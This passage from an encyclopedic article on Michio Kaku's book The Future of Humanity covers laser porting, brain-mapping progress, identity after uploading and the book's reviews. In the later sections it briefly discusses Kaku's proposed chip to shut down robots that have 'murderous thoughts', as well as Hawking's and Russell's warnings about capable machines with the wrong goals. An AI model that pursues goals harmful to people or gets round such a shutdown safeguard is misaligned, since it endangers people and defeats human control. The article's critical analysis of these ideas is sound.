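| Destination | Light's travel time | Data rate | Time to send the map |
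|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 267 megabits per second | 347 days |
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 267 megabits per second | 347 days |
| Mars at its average distance | 12.5 minutes | 25 megabits per second | about 10 years |

A spacecraft carrying the brain map on hard drives would deliver it to the Moon or Mars sooner than the laser would. Kaku told Worrall that astronauts took three days to reach the Moon and would need nine months to reach Mars. The NASA link also ran towards Earth, where a telescope with a 200-inch mirror caught the faint signal, so a traveller leaving Earth would need a big telescope at the other end. During the two-year test, the ground stations received 13.6 terabits in total, less than 0.2 percent of one brain map.

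Engineers will surely build faster links. Sending the map in an hour would require a link about 8,300 times as fast as NASA's top rate, which seems possible for the Moon within Kaku's hundred years.

Sending the map to Alpha Centauri would be much harder, because a laser beam spreads out and the light a telescope collects falls with the square of the distance. The star is about 180,000 times as far away as Psyche was when NASA recorded 25 megabits per second. If the data rate falls in proportion to the light, the same equipment would deliver roughly one bit every twenty minutes. Maintaining 25 megabits per second with this equipment would take about 180,000 relay stations, and sending the map would still take ten years. Larger lasers and telescopes would reduce the number of stations. Kaku would leave the building work to self-replicating robots.

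Someone also has to deliver the receiver, computer and robot body before the first traveller can arrive. Kaku told Curiosity Daily that fusion or antimatter rockets might reach 10 to 50 percent of the speed of light, making the journey to Alpha Centauri about 9 to 44 years long. He told Worrall that laser porting was perhaps the most efficient way "to explore the galaxy", but it can only take people to places that machines have already reached, so it would work better for commuting between settlements than for exploring.

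The computer would then have to run the brain at a useful speed. Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018) describes a 2012 simulation of about 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on an IBM supercomputer. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than a real brain, and the researchers said it was not biologically realistic. At that speed, a traveller would take more than four years to experience one day on the Moon. Supercomputers are much faster now, but a realistic simulation would need much more computation per neuron.

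### How close is a human connectome?

Kaku told Worrall that scientists might have a complete map of the human brain by the end of the century. Afflictor's *By Midcentury, We May Have Brain 2.0* quotes an earlier Reddit session in which he was more optimistic and thought people might have a backup copy of the brain by about 2050.

Researchers have made considerable progress in mapping brains since the book came out. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published one of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. In September 2026 another team published a map that Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* calls the first finished connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives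 the number of neurons, and BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* gives the number of connections.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 | about 520 million |
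| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | about 125 million |
| Human, whole brain | none yet | about 100 billion | about 100 trillion |

Projects count connections differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable. A human brain has about 800,000 times as many connections as the male fly's map. The male fly's map has about 18,000 times as many as the worm's, which amounts to a doubling roughly every three years since 1986. At that pace, a human map would arrive in the early 2080s. Two maps are a weak basis for a trend, and a human map would have to cover more than a million cubic millimetres of brain. Still, Kaku's date of 2100 looks more reasonable than the size of the gap suggests.

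Even if Kaku is right about the date of the first connectome, it would map only one person's brain. He compares the connectome to the human genome, but a single genome was useful to everyone because people share nearly all of their DNA. Each brain has its own wiring, so every laser traveller would need a separate scan.

Kaku's traveller also needs a safe scan at this level of detail, which no existing method offers. Researchers get this detail by cutting a dead brain into very thin slices and imaging them. The Human Connectome Project, which Kaku cites as the basis for laser porting, scanned living volunteers with MRI, but MRI shows only bundles of nerve fibres, not individual neurons.

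### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a full map of a brain's wiring might not capture the person. The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall told Knowing Neurons that brains probably store some memories in how easily each neuron fires, as well as in the connections between neurons. Neurons adjust how easily they fire by changing their ion channels, the gates that let charged particles in and out. A wiring map does not show these changes. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring for forty years and still cannot fully predict the worm's behaviour.

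Another neuroscientist, Rafael Yuste, wants to record the activity of whole groups of neurons because he thinks the brain works mainly at that level. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats wiring as one of three areas of work, alongside recording brain activity and computer modelling. A traveller's map might not need to capture brain activity at a particular moment, though. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and those patients wake up with their memories. But engineers would probably need recordings of brain activity to learn how to turn a map into a working simulation.

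It is unclear how much more the map must include. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* describes a worst case from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, in which the map would have to include every atom in the brain and the computing power needed would not be available in the foreseeable future. In a less extreme case, each connection would need 100 bytes instead of 10 to record the state of the neurons and chemicals around it, and sending the map at NASA's top rate would take nine and a half years.

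### Would the copy be you?

If laser porting works, someone wakes up on the Moon and remembers being in New York a moment ago. The person in New York is still there if the scan was harmless, but dead if it required slicing the brain.

The host of Curiosity Daily told Kaku that a digital version would be "more of a copy". Kaku replied that it would be indistinguishable from the original, and that whether it was really you depended on "how you define you". He said that if you are your body, the digital version is a tape recorder, but if you are the sum of your experiences, knowledge, memories and sensations, it is an immortal version of you. However, he was talking about the likeness built from records such as card payments and Instagram posts. These contain very few of anyone's memories and none of their sensations, so the likeness does not meet his second definition either. He was more cautious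 with Peikoff, calling such a likeness "a near approximation".

His answer fits a connectome copy better, but it does not deal with the original who stays behind. The philosopher Derek Parfit worked through this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also using a trip to Mars. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in the traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica from the radio signal. Later, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart. He has only days to live, but he can talk to his healthy replica on Mars.

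The two cannot both be the original traveller, since they are different people. Parfit argued that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to their later self. The replica has it, so Parfit thought the dying man should regard his situation as about as good as ordinary survival. Many people find this very hard to believe. Parfit would agree with Kaku that memories matter more than the body, but the traveller and the replica would still be two people however "you" is defined.

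In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers sets out one argument that uploading would kill a person and another that the person would survive. If a harmless scan produces a copy, the person who was scanned is clearly still the original, so the copy is someone else. Destroying the original should not turn the copy into that person, so destructive uploading looks like death. In the second argument, doctors replace one percent of a brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. Nobody seems to die in any particular month, so the person should still be there after 100 months. It is hard to say why the same process would be fatal if it took only a few seconds.

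Chalmers is unsure which argument is right about sudden uploads, but he would be happy to upload gradually. His view favours Moravec's surgery over a scan but does little to support laser porting. Even if a patient survives Moravec's operation as a robot, sending that robot's mind to Mars still means making a copy while the robot stays on Earth. Kaku's traveller, who visits three places in a day, would leave a copy at each one unless someone deleted it.

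Frank questions whether the copy would have any experiences at all. In his review of *The Future of Humanity*, excerpted in Literary Hub's *What The Reviewers Say*, he accepts the plans to remake planets but doubts "that we are nothing but our neurons". He had explained why in his 2014 review, quoted in The Week, saying that Kaku treats the brain as "a computer made of meat", while many scientists think that even a full account of its mechanics would not explain what it is like to be someone.

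Frank's 2014 review connects this gap to what Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. But Chalmers thinks a computer that reproduced the brain's workings closely enough would be conscious. Otherwise, in the gradual case, the patient's experience would have to fade or vanish at some point while the patient kept insisting that nothing had changed, which is possible but would be strange. The hard problem therefore does not show that Kaku's avatar would lack consciousness, but it does mean that nobody could prove the avatar was conscious by watching it walk around on the Moon or asking it how it feels.

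## How the book was reviewed

Adam Frank doubted that people are only their neurons, but he liked the book. It spent four weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Book Marks, a review aggregator, rated the reception "positive" overall based on seven reviews. Literary Hub lists them as three raves, one positive review, two mixed ones and one pan.

The trade press liked the book better than the newspapers did. Three of the four favourable reviews came from *Booklist*, *Kirkus* and *Publishers Weekly*, magazines whose short reviews help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Of the four newspapers, only *The New York Times* gave it a rave, in Frank's review. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Christian Science Monitor* ran mixed reviews, and *The Times* of London panned it.

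### Clarity, optimism and science fiction

Frank thought Kaku's strength was "knowing which science fiction ideas are worth following". He liked how Kaku starts from current research and uses films such as *Iron Man* and *Interstellar* to raise questions about the distant future. In Booklist, David Pitt called the book "deeply fascinating". Publishers Weekly found the ideas generally easy to follow, except where Kaku uses string theory, his own field, to explain travel to other universes.

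Kirkus Reviews called the book "exhilarating" but "scattershot". Its reviewer pointed out that interstellar travel needs a revolution in energy that has not begun. Computers have improved enormously since the Second World War, while rocket motors have perhaps tripled in efficiency. Kaku's robots depend on both, because someone has to launch the first robots before they can copy themselves.

Critics disagreed about the writing. Steve Donoghue, in *The Christian Science Monitor*, thought Kaku was in "smooth, perfect control" of his material. Oliver Moody, in *The Times*, found the book "weary, clunkily written and incoherent". Kanjilal (2018), in *Earth is elsewhere*, thought the book was tidily organised but said the writing "fails to move".

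Moody opened his negative review by calling Kaku "an international treasure and a man of infectious enthusiasm". Penguin quotes those words as praise on its page for the book and leaves out the rest. It also quotes Steven Poole of *The Wall Street Journal* on the book's "can-do enthusiasm", but ends the quotation just before he calls it "occasionally even a little silly".

### Is a physicist qualified to write about AI?

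In The Christian Science Monitor, Donoghue complained mainly that a theoretical physicist is no better qualified to speculate about advanced AI than a teenager who posts science videos on YouTube. As evidence, he quoted Kaku's sentence about the fail-safe chip and a reassurance that robots will not be putting people in zoos "anytime soon". He wrote that Kaku's only qualification for such statements was "a sunny disposition". By contrast, Creighton (2018) wrote in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist* that "no one knows more about the world of tomorrow than Michio Kaku."

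Kirkus counted 226 experts in Kaku's acknowledgements, and the book draws on his interviews with Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who both worked on intelligent machines. Kaku had used the same method for an earlier book, *Physics of the Future*. Gershenfeld (2011), in a review of that book, mentions interviews with more than 300 scientists and thinkers. Interviews helped Kaku report what specialists believe, but he does not seem to have got the idea for the chip from any of the people he interviewed. When he proposed it in 2010, he named only Isaac Asimov as a precedent.

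In *Brainiac Says We'll All Be Part of the 'Brain-Net' Someday*, Boyle asked Kaku why a string theorist was writing about neuroscience. Kaku answered that physics had supplied the instruments for watching the brain at work. That is a good reason for a physicist to write about brain scanners. Physics also determines how long a laser signal takes to reach Mars, so his training helps with parts of laser porting. It helps much less with predicting a robot's goals, which is what matters for the chip.

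Still, Donoghue's objection does not show that the chip is a bad idea. Stephen Hawking was also a theoretical physicist, and his warning about highly competent machines with the wrong goals agrees with that of the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Donoghue does not raise the chip's real problems, such as how it would recognise a dangerous plan. Anyone can check these problems without knowing what Kaku studied.

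Donoghue also describes the book's closing chapters, on wormholes and bubble universes, as "completely unmoored from reality", even though he accepts that they are close to Kaku's own field.

### Thin treatment and factual errors

Poole criticised Kaku for covering too much ground to treat any subject in depth. He thought much modern science fiction had more technical detail and more emotional force. The Space Review likewise noted that Kaku usually gives an idea a few pages before moving on. This brevity weakens his discussion of the chip, since the difficult part is how it would recognise a murderous thought.

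Reviewers who knew the space literature noticed gaps in the book. Spasov and the Scottish space writer Duncan Lunan both wished the book had covered the physicist Gerard O'Neill's proposals for large habitats in orbit. Spasov also wanted a section on the cost of leaving Earth, while Kanjilal praised Kaku for recognising that space travel has to make financial sense.

Roberts, in *Sky's Not the Limit*, wrote that Kaku was "scrupulous" about keeping to known or plausible science, though a little vague towards the end. His review also contains a badly mistaken comparison, which could be his error or Kaku's. He writes that at $10,000 per pound, launching a person costs roughly as much as a life-size statue of them in solid gold. Launching a 150-pound person would cost $1.5 million. Gold is about 19 times as dense as a human body, so the statue would weigh nearly 2,900 pounds and cost around $55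 million at the early 2018 gold price of about $19,000 per pound. The person's weight in gold would cost about $2.9 million, which is much closer to the launch cost.

Moody complained of "bizarre sweeping statements and factual mistakes". The Space Review, whose reviewer was probably its editor, Jeff Foust, gives three examples from a single chapter:

- Kaku says that NASA announced its goal of sending people to Mars on 8 October 2015. NASA released a report that day, but it built on earlier statements going back to a speech by President Obama in 2010.
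- He says that the loss of the Mars Observer probe in 1993 doomed NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" approach. The probe was not an example of that approach, because its development had begun earlier.
- He says that China will land astronauts on the Moon by 2025. The reviewer expected it to take up to a decade longer.

The reviewer wondered what other mistakes the book might contain. Lunan found only a couple of errors, all in chapter 6, though he read the 2019 paperback, which might have included corrections.

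The first two mistakes have no bearing on whether self-aware robots would be dangerous. The third is more relevant because it is a forecast about technology, like Kaku's timetable for robots. The year 2025 passed without a Chinese landing. Kaku expected the Moon landing too early and, judging by what AI agents can do in 2026, advances in software much too late, so readers cannot correct his dates by shifting them all in one direction.

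The Space Review also brought up Kaku's campaign against Cassini, NASA's mission to Saturn. The spacecraft ran on plutonium, and before its 1997 launch Kaku warned that an accident could spread radioactive contamination. He accused NASA officials of "bordering on scientific dishonesty" about the risk. Cassini launched safely and worked until September 2017. The book describes some of Cassini's discoveries without mentioning that Kaku had tried to stop the mission.

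Kaku should probably have mentioned the campaign, but Cassini's success does not prove that his fears were unreasonable. Even if the chance of an accident had been one in twenty, the mission would most likely have gone well. The episode also makes his relaxed attitude to AI a little surprising, since in 1997 he wanted to stop a launch because of what might go wrong, but in 2018 he was content to wait until robots were self-aware before adding a safeguard.

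### How old is the chip?

Lunan read the book straight after Kaku's *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). He found the sections on AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology so similar that he kept checking whether he had already read them, but the wording was different. Moody went further, saying that apart from a handful of recent discoveries in astronomy, Kaku could have written the book before many of its potential readers were born.

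Kaku had already described the chip on 29 September 2010, in an answer to Big Think, a website that interviews experts. The question was about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. His answer included the ladder of animals, the phrase "murderous thoughts" and the date of about 2100.

| Date | Where | Level of robots at the time | When robots might become dangerous | Remedy |
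|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Big Think | Insect | At monkey level, probably by 2100 | Chip |
| February 2018 | *The Future of Humanity* | Insect | When self-aware, perhaps by 2100 | Chip |
| February 2018 | Reddit | Bug | Around monkey level, near 2100 | Chip, then merging centuries later |
| Undated, probably 2017 or later | Pacific Citizen | Cockroach | When self-aware, perhaps by 2100 | Chip |

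Kaku's assessment of robots did not change between 2010 and 2018, although machines improved a great deal. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and a program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. These advances are consistent with his timetable because it is so slow. In the 2010 version, robots progress from the level of insects to that of mice, then dogs and cats, then monkeys. If these were three equal steps over 90 years, robots would not reach the level of a mouse until about 2040. Nothing that happened by 2018 could therefore have shown that the timetable was wrong, unless Kaku had counted software.

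His 2010 answer also helps explain why he expected progress to be slow. He thought silicon transistors would soon become too small to work properly, so he doubted that computers would keep getting faster. He expected a "post-silicon era" within 10 to 15 years and thought Silicon Valley could turn into a rust belt. In 2026, AI developers still use silicon chips, and they have gained far more computing power partly by running many of them together.

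Kaku's explanation of the danger changed. In 2010 he said that robots as smart as monkeys could make their own plans and set their own goals. In the book he ties the danger to self-awareness. By 2018 he also said what people should do when the chip stops working, a problem he did not mention in the Big Think answer.

Moody's complaint is fair for some of the other AI material, since self-replicating machines were already an old idea when NASA's study group took them up. But Kaku could not have written about the Human Connectome Project, or the 2017 dispute between Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, before his younger readers were born. Lunan and Kanjilal both thought newcomers would get more out of the book than people who already knew the subject, and Lunan advised newcomers to skip Kaku's earlier books and start with this one.

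Kaku's statements in 2010 and 2018 repeat one prediction, so they should not count as separate evidence. Specialists disagreed far more than his unchanging date suggests. In his 2010 answer, he reported that AI experts at a conference had put the singularity anywhere from 20 to 1,000 years away, while some said it would never come.

### Reviewers and tabloids on the danger of AI

Reviewers said little about whether Kaku's robots would be safe. Publishers Weekly mentioned robots and AI as topics that come up because journeys to the stars are so long. Kirkus listed intelligent robots among his digressions, and Spasov called AI and self-replicating robots "peripheral topics", though he noted that Kaku considers them vital to space travel. The Space Review said in a parenthesis that Kaku was far less concerned about AI than Musk, "at least in the near term". Kaku thinks Musk is right in the long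 term. None of these four reviews discusses whether the chip would work.

The tabloids, in contrast, were very interested in the chip. On 22 February 2018, two days after the book came out, the *Daily Star* ran Rivers's story under a headline about "murderous thoughts". The story did not name the book. It drew on Kaku's Reddit session, where he was answering a user who had asked whether AI would make human labour and intelligence obsolete, and what people would still do better.

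Rivers wrote in the *Daily Star* that humans would need to "act fast", but Kaku had not said that. In the answer Rivers quoted, Kaku put the danger most of a century away. The article therefore gave readers a more urgent warning than Kaku had, and it did not explain how a chip would identify a murderous thought.

RT's *Fear robots, not aliens* (2018), published two days later, covered the chip alongside Kaku's prediction that people will detect an alien civilisation this century. It also mentioned a campaign by Musk and other technology leaders to ban autonomous weapons. These weapons pose a different problem from Kaku's, since a weapon that selects its own targets can kill people without being self-aware or rebelling.

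RT's headline leaves out a similarity between robots and aliens, which is that both could harm people without ill will. Kaku told the Reddit users that aliens would probably be peaceful, but could still do harm if they were indifferent to people and found them in the way. He gave the example of *The War of the Worlds*, saying that its Martians do not hate people. This closely resembles Hawking's point about the dam builder and the anthill. Yet in the same session, Kaku proposed protecting people from robots with a chip that checks for murderous thoughts.
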